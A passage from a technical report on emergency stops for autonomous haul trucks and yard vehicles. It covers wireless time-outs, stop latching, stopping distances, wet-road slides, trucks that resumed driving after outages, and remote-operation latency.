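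Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop. That is often acceptable for a machine bolted to a factory floor. A moving truck that loses power rolls on unless its brakes apply automatically, as spring brakes do when they lose the pressure that holds them off. Even if they do, the truck may have lost its steering. A category 1 stop usually suits a vehicle better because it keeps the steering and brake controls working until the truck is at rest. ISO's mining standard is consistent with this, since it requires an electrical supply that can keep the machine's systems running until it has halted.

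### When the radio link drops

A broken radio link cannot carry a stop message, so wireless controls treat a loss of signal as a command to stop. IEC 62745, *Safety of machinery* (2017), the international standard for wireless machine controls, distinguishes an active stop, in which the device sends a stop message, from a passive stop, in which the machine stops because no valid signal has arrived.

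When nobody is giving a command, the device sends "neutral frames", short messages that show the link is alive without moving anything. Each valid frame restarts a timer in the receiver, and if the timer runs out, the receiver triggers a stop without any human action. A flat battery, interference and a device carried out of range therefore all trigger a stop. IEC also requires an easy way to stop the device transmitting, such as a battery that comes out without a tool. A worker whose stop button has jammed could still stop the machine by pulling out the battery.

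The manufacturer must declare the time-out, which is how long the receiver waits. IEC leaves the value to the risk assessment but recommends no more than 0.5 seconds. Ding and colleagues set theirs at up to 192 milliseconds, and Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024), in *Trajectory Guidance*, used 80 milliseconds on a remotely driven prototype taxi. At 40 km/h a truck travels 0.9 metres in 80 milliseconds, 2.1 metres in 192 milliseconds and 5.6 metres in half a second. With a two-second time-out it would travel 22 metres while nobody could stop it remotely.

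The time-out also limits how long the radio link can delay an emergency stop. If the link fails just as the worker presses the button, the stop message is lost, but the truck still brakes when the timer runs out.

A very short time-out causes false stops, because radio links routinely lose frames. In an invented example, a device sends a frame every 50 milliseconds, or 72,000 an hour, and the link loses one in a hundred at random. With a time-out of 100 milliseconds, two lost frames in a row stop the truck, which happens about seven times an hour (72,000 × 0.01²). With a time-out of 200 milliseconds, it takes four in a row, which happens about once in 1,400 hours. A fleet of 50 trucks would still have a false stop roughly every 28 hours.

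Real losses come in bursts, so the longer time-outs would cause more unnecessary stops than this arithmetic predicts. A truck that passes behind a rock face may lose every frame for 0.3 seconds on each trip. A time-out of 0.2 seconds would stop it there every time, while one of 0.5 seconds would let it through. Moving between radio masts can also cause gaps. Ding and colleagues could use a short time-out partly because their robot stayed within range of one access point, whereas a haul truck moves between access points many times a day.

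False stops interrupt production, and the hard braking can start a slide on a wet ramp. They also give the site a reason to lengthen the time-out. More radio masts would shorten the signal gaps without adding to the blind travel, but they cost more than changing the time-out.

The passive stop protects only against a lost link. If the link is working but the remote operator is looking elsewhere, the neutral frames keep arriving and the truck keeps driving.

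### Latching and reset

An emergency stop button latches, meaning that it stays engaged and the stop command stays in force until somebody deliberately releases it. If the stop lasted only while a fitter held the button, the truck could drive off when the fitter let go and walked behind it to look at a leaking hose.

Resetting the button must not set the machine moving either. ISO's 1996 emergency stop standard requires a separate action to restart it, and forbids a restart until every pressed button has been reset. If the fitter and a colleague have both pressed buttons, resetting only the colleague's does not allow the truck to restart.

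IEC adds rules for radio devices. A person has to reset the stop at the device that triggered it, so the fitter who carries the device decides when the truck may move again. A power cut must not clear the stop, and nobody can reset it while the system detects a fault. When a lost link comes back, the receiver ignores driving commands until it receives a frame showing the controls in neutral. Otherwise, a joystick still held forward would move the machine when the signal returned.

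IEC also suggests extra reset buttons at fixed points where a person can see whether the danger area is clear. Control room staff who reset their own all-stop usually can't see the area, and ISO's mining standard requires only that an operator intervene before the machines move again.

### How reliable the stop has to be

Engineers rate a safety function by the probability that it fails dangerously in an hour of operation. A dangerous failure leaves the vehicle unable to stop on demand. A fault that stops the vehicle unnecessarily does not count towards this rate.

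ISO 13849-1 grades reliability in performance levels from a to e, with e the most reliable, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3. The table converts the limits for the upper levels into failures per year for a fleet of 50 trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year.

| Rating | Dangerous failures per hour, upper limit | Failures a year across the fleet at that limit |
|---|---|---|
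| Performance level c (within SIL 1) | 3 in a million | 0.9 |
| Performance level d (SIL 2) | 1 in a million | 0.3 |
| Performance level e (SIL 3) | 1 in 10 million | 0.03 |

The performance level depends on how much redundancy the design has, how long its components last before they fail dangerously, what share of those failures the system detects by itself, and how well it resists common-cause failures. Ding and colleagues quote a Siemens example of a fixed emergency stop in which either of two separate switches can cut the power. Its failure rate is 7.35 per billion hours, so the fleet in the table would have one dangerous failure in about 450 years.

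IEC's wireless standard requires at least SIL 1 or performance level c, so a fleet that only just complied could have nearly one dangerous failure a year. It also requires that no single fault disable a stop and that, wherever reasonably practicable, the system detect the fault before the stop is next needed. These rules matter as much as the failure rate, because a failed stop does harm only if the fault is still undetected when danger arises.

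Radio adds a type of failure that wired buttons hardly have, which is that noise can corrupt a message so that it passes for a valid one. IEC limits the rate of such undetected errors to 1% of the failure rate specified for the stop, and calculates it as

Λ = *R* × *ν* × *b*,

where *R* is the probability that a corrupted frame gets through undetected, *ν* is the number of safety messages an hour and *b* is the number of receivers. For one truck that receives 72,000 frames an hour at performance level c, Λ has to stay below 3 in 100 million, so *R* has to be below about 4 in 10 trillion. The standard's basic limit for any single frame is 1 in 100 million, which is 24,000 times looser. Designers close the gap by adding longer check codes to each frame.

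These ratings don't cover the person who presses the button or whether the truck has room to stop. In the hypothetical fleet described earlier, the chance *s* that stops and remote operators fail in a dangerous encounter was one in a thousand. If the truck is already too close to stop at the start of one dangerous encounter in 20, *s* is at least 0.05, or 50 times the earlier figure, even if the stop is rated at performance level e.

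### How far the vehicle travels

The stopping distance is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes bite and *a* is the deceleration after that. The first term is the distance that the vehicle covers at full speed. It grows in proportion to speed, while the second term, the braking distance, grows with the square of the speed.

For example, if a person takes 1.5 seconds to react, the radio link adds 0.3 and the brakes take 0.5 to respond, *t* is 2.3 seconds. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres a second, the truck covers 25.6 metres before it starts to slow. If it then decelerates at 3 m/s², it needs another 20.6 metres to stop, for a total of about 46 metres. On a wet road where it decelerates at only 1.5 m/s², the total is about 67 metres. At 15 km/h on a dry road, it is about 12.5 metres.

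Published values support some of these inputs and undermine one of them.

| Input | Illustration | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| Person reacts | 1.5 s | 1 s for a driver who is waiting for the signal |
| Radio link | 0.3 s | about 0.07 s on a test track |
| Brakes respond | 0.5 s | 0.5 s for the lightest vehicles, 2.5 s for the heaviest |
| Deceleration, dry and level | 3 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |

The link delay comes from Majstorovic and colleagues, who measured the time from the operator's press of an on-screen emergency stop button to the start of the taxi's stop manoeuvre. They tested one vehicle on a private mobile network, so a busy mine network may well be slower. Cutting the link delay from 0.3 to 0.07 seconds saves only 2.6 metres at 40 km/h.

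The other values come from the American rules for surface metal and nonmetal mines, in eCFR's *Safety Devices and Maintenance Requirements*. The rules set the longest stopping distance allowed in a brake test, so these values are allowances, and a well-maintained truck may do better. The heaviest class starts at 400,000 pounds, or 181 tonnes. A truck that carries 290 tonnes, like the one delivered to Nevada Gold Mines, is in that class by the weight of its load alone. If the brakes take 2.5 seconds to respond instead of 0.5, the illustrative truck needs about 68 metres to stop from 40 km/h on a dry road, instead of 46. The half-second used in the illustration suits only light vehicles.

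The American test takes place on packed, dry and generally level ground, at no more than 20 miles an hour (32 km/h). Haul roads have ramps, and on a 10% descent gravity reduces deceleration by about 1 m/s². The truck that slows at 3 m/s² on the flat then slows at about 2 m/s², and needs about 56 metres to stop from 40 km/h even with quick brakes. If the ramp is also wet, leaving only about 0.5 m/s², the truck needs more than 140 metres, so an operator can hardly allow that speed there. The French text of the current mining standard, ISO's *Engins de terrassement et exploitation minière* (2019), lets a manufacturer run the brake test at the highest speed that the control system permits on a slope, and gives 40 km/h on slopes of 8 to 10% as an example. The result then applies only while that speed limit remains in place.

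The test report does not include the whole distance a vehicle travels during a remote stop. For a truck with a driver, the test starts when the driver presses the pedal, but for an autonomous machine, ISO starts the measurement when the brake system receives the onboard command. This leaves out the time taken by the person and the radio, which in the illustration is 1.8 seconds, or 20 metres at 40 km/h. ISO recommends, but does not require, that suppliers state the expected and maximum delay before a remote stop activates the brakes. A safety case that uses the test distance without adding these delays will put the stopping point well short of where the truck actually stops.

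### Stopping without a person

A protective stop skips the person and the radio link. If the sensors and computer take 0.2 seconds and the brakes 0.5, the delay falls from 2.3 to 0.7 seconds, and the truck at 40 km/h stops in about 28 metres on a dry road and 49 on a wet one. Both distances are 18 metres shorter than with a person. The saving is a larger share of the stopping distance at low speed, where the delay accounts for most of the distance when a person triggers the stop. From 15 km/h, the truck stops in about 6 metres instead of 12.5.

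Brakes that take 2.5 seconds to respond remove much of this advantage. The heaviest class of truck still needs about 51 metres to stop from 40 km/h when the stop is triggered onboard. The truck in the 2014 water cart collision was travelling at about that speed when it detected the cart, too late to stop.

The sensors also have to detect obstacles far enough ahead. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a monitor for an autonomous delivery van that calculates a safe zone in front of the vehicle from its speed and steering angle. If a laser scanner finds an obstacle in the zone, the monitor triggers an emergency stop, and a remote operator looks at the live sensor data and decides whether the van may go on. In a field test, the researchers drove a full-size vehicle at 5 to 20 metres a second towards a fixed object, and they report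 that the system requested the stop one metre before impact. Taken literally, that is far too late, because stopping within one metre even from 5 metres a second takes a deceleration of 12.5 m/s², four times the value assumed above for a truck. The researchers may mean that the vehicle came to rest a metre short of the object. Either way, a safety case must show how far away the sensors detect an obstacle, as well as that they detect it.

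A protective stop also depends on the vehicle detecting obstacles itself, unless a digital boundary or another vehicle's beacon triggers the stop. Anyone who makes the substitution claim therefore cannot rely on the faster stop.

### When a person can stop the vehicle in time

Turning the formula round gives the highest speed from which a vehicle can stop within a gap *D*:

*v* = √((*a* × *t*)² + 2*a* × *D*) − *a* × *t*.

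The table shows this speed in km/h, rounded down, for the illustrative values above. Deceleration is 1.5 m/s² on the wet road and 3 m/s² in the other columns. "Slow brakes" take 2.5 seconds to respond.

| Gap when the danger becomes visible | Person, dry road | Person, wet road | Person, dry road, slow brakes | Onboard stop, dry road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 12 | 10 | 7 | 21 |
| 20 m | 21 | 18 | 14 | 32 |
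| 30 m | 29 | 23 | 20 | 41 |
| 50 m | 42 | 33 | 31 | 55 |

A human-triggered stop works only at speeds up to about 12 km/h in a yard where a person can step out from between two rows of containers ten metres ahead. For a heavy haul truck at 40 km/h, somebody has to see the danger about 70 metres ahead on a dry road, and further ahead on a wet one. The trucks at the Yimin mine run at up to 50 km/h, and at that speed they would need about 64 metres with quick brakes and 92 metres with slow ones.

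The distances in the table are for a stationary obstacle. From 40 km/h the illustrative truck takes six seconds to stop, including the delay, and a pick-up coming towards it at 30 km/h travels 50 metres in that time. The two therefore need 96 metres between them, compared with 46 metres if the pick-up were parked. Designers of factory safeguards assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second, which is nearly ten metres in six seconds, so someone well clear of the road when the operator starts to react can be in front of the truck before it stops.

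When the gap is too short, the stop may still reduce the speed of the impact. With quick brakes on a dry road, a truck travelling at 40 km/h hits an obstacle 40 metres away at about 22 km/h. At 30 metres it hits at about 35 km/h, and at less than about 26 metres it hits before it begins to slow. If two machines collide, the lower speed may mean a dented guard instead of a wrecked cab, but it makes little difference to a person on foot in front of a loaded haul truck.

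All these figures are for a person who is already looking at the danger. A controller who supervises 25 trucks is usually looking at something else, and also has a reason to hesitate, because an all-stop halts the whole fleet. Checking the screen again before stopping every truck for a possible false alarm is reasonable, but at 40 km/h each second of checking adds 11 metres to the distance travelled. A road worker with a portable device has a better view and stops only the machines in range, but that range must be longer than the stopping distance.

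Human-triggered stops work best against dangers that develop slowly. A call to the control room was enough to stop the autonomous drill that crossed the line of cones in 2018. Such a call takes much longer than 2.3 seconds, but a drill moving at 2 km/h travels less than six metres during a ten-second call. Human-triggered stops also work well when a truck is heading for a rock fall several hundred metres away, or when somebody has just found that a road is wrong on the map.

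At a crossing, the danger may become visible only two or three seconds before the collision, and a remote stop at haul-road speed will usually come too late. ISO's 1996 standard treated the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards. An operator who wants to rely on it to protect people on foot has to slow the vehicles down. At a walking pace of 5 km/h, a vehicle with quick brakes on a dry road travels about 3.5 metres from the start of the human reaction to standstill.

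## Is a stopped vehicle a safe vehicle?

A vehicle that stops in time is still a very heavy machine standing wherever it happened to stop, yet the argument's third assumption is that the danger is over. WorkSafe WA's code of practice for autonomous mines sets a stricter test, defining a safe state as one in which a hazardous event is unlikely "if autonomous activity continues". A truck standing on a ramp with its brakes on passes this test only if it stays there, other traffic can cope with it, and the person who comes to recover it is safe. Mines have had incidents in which each of these conditions failed. On slippery roads, hard braking can also make a truck lose control before it stops.

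### Braking on a slippery road

A tyre can grip the road only up to a limit, and braking and steering draw on the same grip. For a truck on a bend, the limit is

√(*b*² + (*v*²/*R*)²) ≤ *μ* × *g*,

where *b* is the deceleration that the brakes demand from the tyres, *v* is the speed, *R* is the radius of the bend, *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *g* is 9.8 m/s².

Suppose a truck drives down a wet 10% ramp through a bend with a radius of 60 metres, and *μ* is 0.25. The tyres can then provide about 2.5 m/s² in total. At 40 km/h, holding the bend takes 2.1 m/s². Because cornering and braking forces act at right angles, this leaves 1.3 m/s² for braking. The slope cancels 1.0 of that, so the truck can at first slow at only about 0.35 m/s². More grip becomes available for braking as the speed falls, but even with perfect braking the truck needs about 60 metres to stop once the brakes engage.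 If the control system commands 3 m/s² instead, the wheels can lock, and the truck then cannot steer. At 20 km/h, the same truck could stop on the same bend in about 11 metres.

In some of the ten wet-road incidents in the Western Australian summaries, the truck slid further after it braked hard. In a February 2016 case quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, a truck lost traction on a freshly watered road near an excavator, braked and slid out of its lane. It steered back and kept to the lane for about 45 metres. When its body crossed the edge of the lane again, the system triggered a stop. The truck braked heavily, slid about 20 metres more and stopped about four metres outside the lane.

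In July 2017 an empty truck was descending a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. Medium braking slowed it to 9 km/h while it was still in its lane. It then strayed from its programmed path, which triggered critical braking, and slid sideways into the earth bank. The mine had overwatered the ramp, and an engineering analysis found that the truck "operated as designed".

In both cases the trucks were designed to brake hard on leaving the lane, which works only if the tyres still have grip. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that emergency braking was the best response to a slide. In the rule's defence, a truck that leaves its lane without braking may carry on towards the edge of the ramp, and the 2017 truck had already slowed to 9 km/h when the hard braking began. But a sliding truck may roll over instead of just hitting a bank. In May 2018 one turned through about 90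 degrees as it slid down a wet ramp, and rolled onto its side when it reached dry ground.

Two of the ten slides ended in a collision with another autonomous truck. The better documented collision happened on 16 March 2019 at Jimblebar, a BHP iron ore mine in Western Australia. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*, on the news site Mining.com, reports that an empty truck travelling at about 14 km/h and a loaded one at 27 km/h collided at around 11 pm after heavy rain. It also reports BHP's explanation that both trucks had lost traction. The state's director of mines safety, Andrew Chaplyn, told the transport publication ATN that the empty truck had lost traction and slid into the loaded truck's path. Nobody was working nearby, and no one was injured.

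BHP had a procedure for slowing its autonomous trucks but had not applied it, because the weather changed suddenly. The regulator ordered the mine to put adequate controls in place while it investigated. In February 2020, again after rain, one autonomous truck ran into the back of another on a ramp at a Western Australian mine.

The remedy is to slow the trucks before their tyres lose grip, and at Jimblebar that depended on someone acting before the storm made the road slippery. Controllers cannot see the state of the road directly. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that they rely on people in the pit to report it, and that companies are moving more controllers to distant centres. A mine could instead have the system lower the speed limit for a whole road as soon as one truck's wheels slip, although that first truck would still hit the slippery patch at full speed.

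Slides by autonomous trucks are still common. The Government of British Columbia's weekly summaries list at least 18 between 22 December 2025 and 15 March 2026, and in at least 11 of them the truck ended up in the oncoming lane.

| Week of the summary | Slides by autonomous trucks | Came to rest in the oncoming lane | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–28 December 2025 | 5 | 5 | One slid about 123 metres |
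| 29 December–4 January | 3 | 1 | A loaded truck at about 17 km/h slid 25 metres into cable arches |
| 5–11 January 2026 | 2 | 2 | The trucks slid about 50 and 56 metres |
| 26 January–1 February | 1 | 1 | The truck was descending a ramp at about 43 km/h |
| 16–22 February | 1 | Not stated | The truck spun on a ramp and slid backwards |
| 23 February–1 March | 5 | 2 | A loaded truck spun 180 degrees and slid about 75 metres in its lane |
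| 9–15 March | 1 | 0 | The truck spun 90 degrees on a ramp |

The entries do not include causes, so some of these trucks may have lost grip before they braked. They do show that a truck on a bad surface can travel well past its planned stopping distance. In mid-December, the Government of British Columbia recorded an autonomous truck that slid about 94 metres from 33 km/h. If that was its speed when the slide began, it slowed at an average of about 0.45 m/s², less than a sixth of the deceleration assumed earlier for a dry, level road. On the dry road, it would have stopped within 14 metres after the brakes took hold.

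Trucks with drivers slid too. The Government of British Columbia recorded a loaded one that slid about 400 metres that December, also from about 33 km/h. The summaries don't show that autonomous trucks slide more often. But a safety case that relies on stopping must still account for slides, even if a human driver might also have slid. Slides also happen outside winter. In June 2026, according to the Government of British Columbia, an empty autonomous truck slid beside a grader on a ramp, turned completely around and came to rest in the opposite lane.

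### Trucks that set off again

A truck that stops as intended may start moving again. An emergency stop stays in effect until somebody resets it, but a protective stop often ends when its cause disappears. If a grader crosses a truck's lane, the truck waits and then drives on by itself. Mines need this, since otherwise somebody would have to release a truck every time a vehicle came too close. At some Western Australian mines, this waiting condition is called "exception mode". All the brakes are on, but the truck still has its last command and will carry it out when the obstruction is gone.

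This feature nearly killed or maimed two workers in December 2019. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the department that then regulated mines in the state, describes what happened. A trailer that supplied wireless coverage to the autonomous system failed, and two autonomous trucks stopped. Staff believed that the outage had cut off every vehicle in the area and that none of the autonomous trucks could start moving again. They sent two workers to board the stopped trucks and drive them out, and gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.

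The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their links, although neither truck had lost its own. The control system had projected a safety bubble around the disconnected vehicles that the trucks could not enter. While the two workers were moving to board, somebody deactivated the last of those vehicles, which removed the only bubble still holding the trucks. They resumed their last command, gave two blasts of the horn and drove forward. One worker got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

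After the trailer failed, every part of the system worked as its designers intended. Deactivating the vehicles must have looked like a routine step in recovering from an outage, but it released the trucks. An analysis of how each component could fail would probably have missed this, as Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue.

DMIRS also found that the wireless network had little redundancy, that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls, and that earlier communication problems may have dulled the workers' sense of danger. The trucks did not detect a person about to board. Anyone making the substitution claim has no evidence that the trucks would, so they must rely entirely on people knowing when a truck is safe to approach.

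An earlier collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine, also in Western Australia, followed a lost connection. On 11 February 2019, an autonomous truck reversed at low speed into a parked one. According to a press account that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, the autonomous truck had stopped when the Wi-Fi dropped out. When coverage returned, its laser scanner detected the truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but it then reversed into the parked truck.

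Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, denied that the autonomous system had failed. The company also said that nobody had been at risk of injury, according to Burton's (2019) *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*. In Mining.com's *Not so autonomous*, Gaines points to the 24.7 million kilometres the company's autonomous trucks had travelled safely since 2012. That distance is relevant to how often such collisions happen, but it does not explain this one.

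Burgess-Limerick and colleagues conclude that there was apparently some kind of failure involving a communications error between the truck and the control room, and that the consequences could have been serious if an occupied light vehicle had been behind the truck. The denial and the press account can both be true if Fortescue did not count the Wi-Fi network as part of the autonomous system, or if each component did what its designers intended. Neither explanation would be enough to support a safety case, which has to cover the network and the design as well as the components.

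In August 2023, the return of a lost communications link put an excavator operator in danger at Goonyella, a coal mine in Queensland. According to the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023), communications failed on an autonomous circuit, and the operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. Communications returned while the operator was on the way back, and an autonomous truck that had been waiting in position began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom out of the way in time, and the truck damaged it. The operator was unhurt.

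The state's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, said the equipment had no defects, according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly. In the same article, the union's safety representative, Jason Hill, called the incident a failure of safety systems and argued that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground in the area. The two views don't necessarily conflict, since a system with no defective parts can still start a truck at the wrong moment.

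Hill's rule would have prevented both the Goonyella collision and the near miss of December 2019, but it works only if the mine knows who is on foot. An excavator's beacon broadcasts the machine's position but does not show whether its operator has climbed down. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate asked mines to consider a function that recognises when the operator is out of the seat. It also asked whether they sound an alarm and make contact with every operator on the circuit before a restart. In the December 2019 near miss, the horn sounded and left the workers just enough time to react.

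Latching every protective stop would keep trucks from setting off by themselves, but someone would have to release each one. A controller releasing a truck from a screen may not know who is standing beside it, and WorkSafe WA lists remote restarts without that awareness among the risks of autonomous mining. If a worker goes out to release the truck instead, every stop puts a person next to it. With the longer time-out in the earlier invented example, a fleet of 50 trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year would have about 215 false stops a year from random radio losses alone, each requiring an extra visit.

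Latching a truck's stop throughout each visit is safer than latching only the stops that follow a lost link. The control room suspends the truck before anyone sets out towards it and keeps it suspended until that person reports being clear. Latching only after a lost link would have failed in December 2019, because the two trucks' own links were working.

### Telling a waiting truck from a parked one

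From the ground, a truck in exception mode looks much like one that is out of service, since both stand still with their brakes on. The trucks in the December 2019 near miss had indicator lights to show their mode, but the workers did not observe the lights, and DMIRS found that people did not clearly understand what the trucks would do in each mode. It told mines to define the states in which a worker may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field.

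Lights help most if one signal means the truck is safe to approach and anything else, including a dead lamp, means keep away. But they still depend on workers looking at them, and a worker who has walked up to a hundred stationary trucks sees little reason to check, particularly after an outage that everyone believes has stopped the whole fleet.

People inside a truck can also mistake its mode. In June 2014 a worker was in the cab of an autonomous truck to calibrate it, and apparently switched it to manual by accident. The software handed control to the worker, who did not know it, so nobody was driving. Fifteen seconds later the truck climbed the earth bank beside the road. The worker was unhurt.

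Remote controls can cause the same confusion. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a blast-hole drill that an operator runs remotely with a wireless Xbox controller. Each control's effect depends on whether the drill is drilling, setting up or travelling. They suggest using sounds to signal the mode, since an operator can hear them while looking elsewhere.

Physical isolation is more reliable than a light because, once in place, it does not require the worker to interpret anything. Before the worker climbs the ladder, the control room suspends the truck, and the worker checks the light, locks the truck so that no command can move it, and keeps the key.

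In December 2025, a lubrication worker in British Columbia boarded an autonomous truck without the required protection, skipping at least part of the isolation procedure. The Government of British Columbia describes the incident in one line and does not say whether the truck was ready to move. Lubrication is routine servicing, so isolation has to work on ordinary days as well as after a breakdown. Workers are less likely to expect trouble during routine servicing, and a busy worker can save a few minutes by skipping isolation.

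### Where the vehicle stops

A stop button stops the truck wherever it is. This is usually harmless on a level, empty road, but on a ramp the brakes and tyres must both hold the truck against gravity. A 10% slope requires a coefficient of friction of at least 0.1, and wet ice can provide less. The Government of British Columbia recorded a parked delivery truck sliding about 45 metres in late January 2026 and, a month later, a parked service truck sliding about 25 metres into a parked haul truck. These were ordinary vehicles, but an autonomous truck would have no better grip on the same ice.

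A stopped vehicle can also start moving if its brakes release. In November 2018 a BHP train in Western Australia left without its driver when, according to Mining.com, an emergency brake turned itself off. BHP deliberately derailed the train.

A stopped truck also becomes an obstacle, like the one on the ramp in the October 2018 collision. On a slippery road, the worker who recovers the truck may face the same conditions that stopped it. In November 2025, after an autonomous truck slid while leaving a workshop, a guide took control and tried to move it. The truck slid backwards more than 80 metres into an earth bank, according to the Government of British Columbia. The first slide had endangered nobody inside the truck, but a person was in control of it during the second.

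Fires are another reason to send people to a stopped truck. The Government of British Columbia recorded a tyre fire on an autonomous truck in October 2025, and at least four more autonomous trucks caught fire by early March. These included grid box fires in the weeks to 2 November and 8 March (the grid box gets rid of braking energy as heat) and an engine fire in mid-February. Mine rescue crews attended all four later fires.

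An empty cab is an advantage in a fire. It was also an advantage in January 2018, when lightning struck an autonomous truck in Western Australia and a tyre exploded, damaging the cab. But the rescue crew still has to drive into the autonomous zone, perhaps along a ramp that the burning truck is blocking. WorkSafe WA's code calls for emergency procedures that can isolate all or part of the zone and shut down the machines in it. The code also recommends that someone from the autonomous team brief the rescuers and escort them if necessary.

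Stopping in a better place can reduce many of these problems. WorkSafe WA asks designers to plan park-ups, where trucks can stand away from traffic, and to separate autonomous machines there from people and manned vehicles. In a port or freight yard, the equivalent is a bay clear of gates, rail crossings and fire lanes. The German accident insurers likewise define a safe state as one that, among other things, obstructs people and traffic as little as possible.

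Reaching a park-up means driving on after something has gone wrong. A truck with failing brakes should stop where it is, but WorkSafe WA suggests considering restricted modes of operation after some non-critical faults. A truck that has only lost its radio link, for example, could drive slowly to a lay-by 300 metres ahead. At 10 km/h the trip would take nearly two minutes. Nobody could stop the truck remotely during that time, so its own sensors and software would have to detect anyone on the road.

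Anyone who makes the substitution claim has not shown that the truck can drive safely unaided, so they must have it stop wherever the link fails, even on a ramp, in an intersection or on the only way out of the pit. A developer who can prove that ability could let the truck drive to a safer place before stopping, at least after faults that leave the brakes, steering and sensors working.

Moving the truck from a distance would avoid sending someone up the ladder. DMIRS told mines to consider driving stranded trucks remotely or using "follow me" operation, in which the truck presumably trails a manned vehicle. Remote operators at Muuga can already drive a tractor past an obstacle that its software cannot handle. After a network failure, though, an operator cannot drive the truck until the link returns, and must then be able to see anyone who has walked up to it in the meantime.

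## What can a remote operator see and do in time?

The argument's fourth assumption is that a remote operator, using camera pictures and a radio link, can see who is standing beside a stopped truck before restarting it and can notice a danger in time to stop a moving one. Research on remote operation mostly supports this assumption for slow vehicles and for vehicles that have already stopped. The substitution claim depends on the operator noticing what a moving vehicle has missed, and the research offers much less support for that.

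### Driving, answering and watching

In teleoperation, an operator drives one vehicle continuously. In remote supervision, the operator responds when a vehicle stops and asks for help with something its software cannot handle. The operator also watches for dangers and stops a vehicle that has missed one. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the large driverless-car companies still rely on people for monitoring, guidance and driving.

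*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) proposes definitions that separate driving a vehicle remotely from assisting it by how the operator and the vehicle interact, not by the equipment used. A person at a desk with a steering wheel and pedals may only be assisting.

| Job | Attention | Delay | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | One vehicle, all the time | Short and steady | Must show obstacles beyond the stopping distance |
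| Answering requests | One vehicle at a time, for a few minutes | Seconds are tolerable while the vehicle stands still | Must show what is blocking the way and who is nearby |
| Watching for missed dangers | Every vehicle, all the time | Has to fit into the few seconds before a collision | Must show every side of every moving vehicle |

Watching is the hardest task because the operator gets no alert showing where to look. When a vehicle stops and requests help, the operator knows which one needs attention. But a vehicle's software can't raise an alarm about a pedestrian it has failed to detect. The operator has to find the right vehicle, see the danger on its cameras and act, all within the time a stop takes.

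*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) examined operations centres for driverless fleets on behalf of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Some companies assign each operator a fixed set of vehicles, while others send each request to the next free operator. A queue needs fewer people, but nobody looks closely at a vehicle until it sends a request. Assigned operators can keep watch, although they may lose vigilance when little happens, and each can cover only a limited number of vehicles. Neither arrangement tends to cover stopping a vehicle that has not requested help, so a separate team may have to do it.

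Most of the published experiments are about driving and answering rather than watching.

### Driving with a delayed picture

A remote driver sees events late because the camera has to capture each image, a computer compress it, the network carry it and a screen display it. The driver's steering also takes effect late, because the command has to travel back and the vehicle's steering has to move. Engineers measure the first delay from the camera lens to the screen ("glass to glass") and the second from the driver's steering wheel to the vehicle's ("motion to motion").

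*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports latency on commercial networks with the vehicle standing still, based on more than 100 measurements per experiment. On 4G, the median was 202 milliseconds for the picture, 318 for the steering and 516 for the whole loop. On 5G, the whole loop took 498 milliseconds. The improvement was limited because the 5G network shared its core with the 4G network.

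Two other groups tested moving vehicles over mobile networks. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compares steering commands with the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving. *Results of remotely controlled shunting* (Rappo, Wyss and Napoli, 2026) describes trials in which Swiss Federal Railways had train drivers control a locomotive remotely. For drones, *ReDrone5G* (2026) compares a private 5G network in Trondheim, Norway, with a public one.

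| Vehicle and network | Part of the loop | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, private 5G | Video | 43 ms on average | *ReDrone5G* |
| Drone, public 5G | Video | 78 ms on average | *ReDrone5G* |
| Drone, private 5G | Command and reply | 68 ms on average, under 76 ms in 99% of cases | *ReDrone5G* |
| Test vehicle, commercial 5G | Video and steering | 498 ms median | *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* |
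| Locomotive, public 4G and 5G | Remote control as a whole | About 500 ms on average, from 300 to 750 | Rappo and colleagues |
| Test vehicle, 5G | Steering response | Up to 750 ms | *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* |

The drone's private network cut the video delay by about 35 milliseconds, a small part of the 500-millisecond total. On the road vehicles, much of the delay arises in the cameras, computers and steering, so a better network may bring only a small gain. A private network does give a site control over coverage and over who else uses the network. Muthakana and colleagues found no commercial driverless fleets in yards or ports that use public 5G. Fernride uses private 4G or 5G, and Outrider uses its own Wi-Fi with a public mobile network as a fallback. *Validating private 5G for remote and automated yard crane operations*, a white paper from the crane manufacturer Konecranes,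 reports that private 5G was reliable enough for remotely operated cranes in ports, provided that engineers design the network for the purpose.

Variation in the delay can be worse than the delay itself. A driver who knows that the vehicle always responds half a second late can learn to steer early. If the delay jumps between 300 and 750 milliseconds, a vehicle at 20 km/h responds 1.7 to 4.2 metres beyond where the driver's screen shows it, and the driver cannot tell where. In earlier experiments summarised in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), remote drivers coped better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones.

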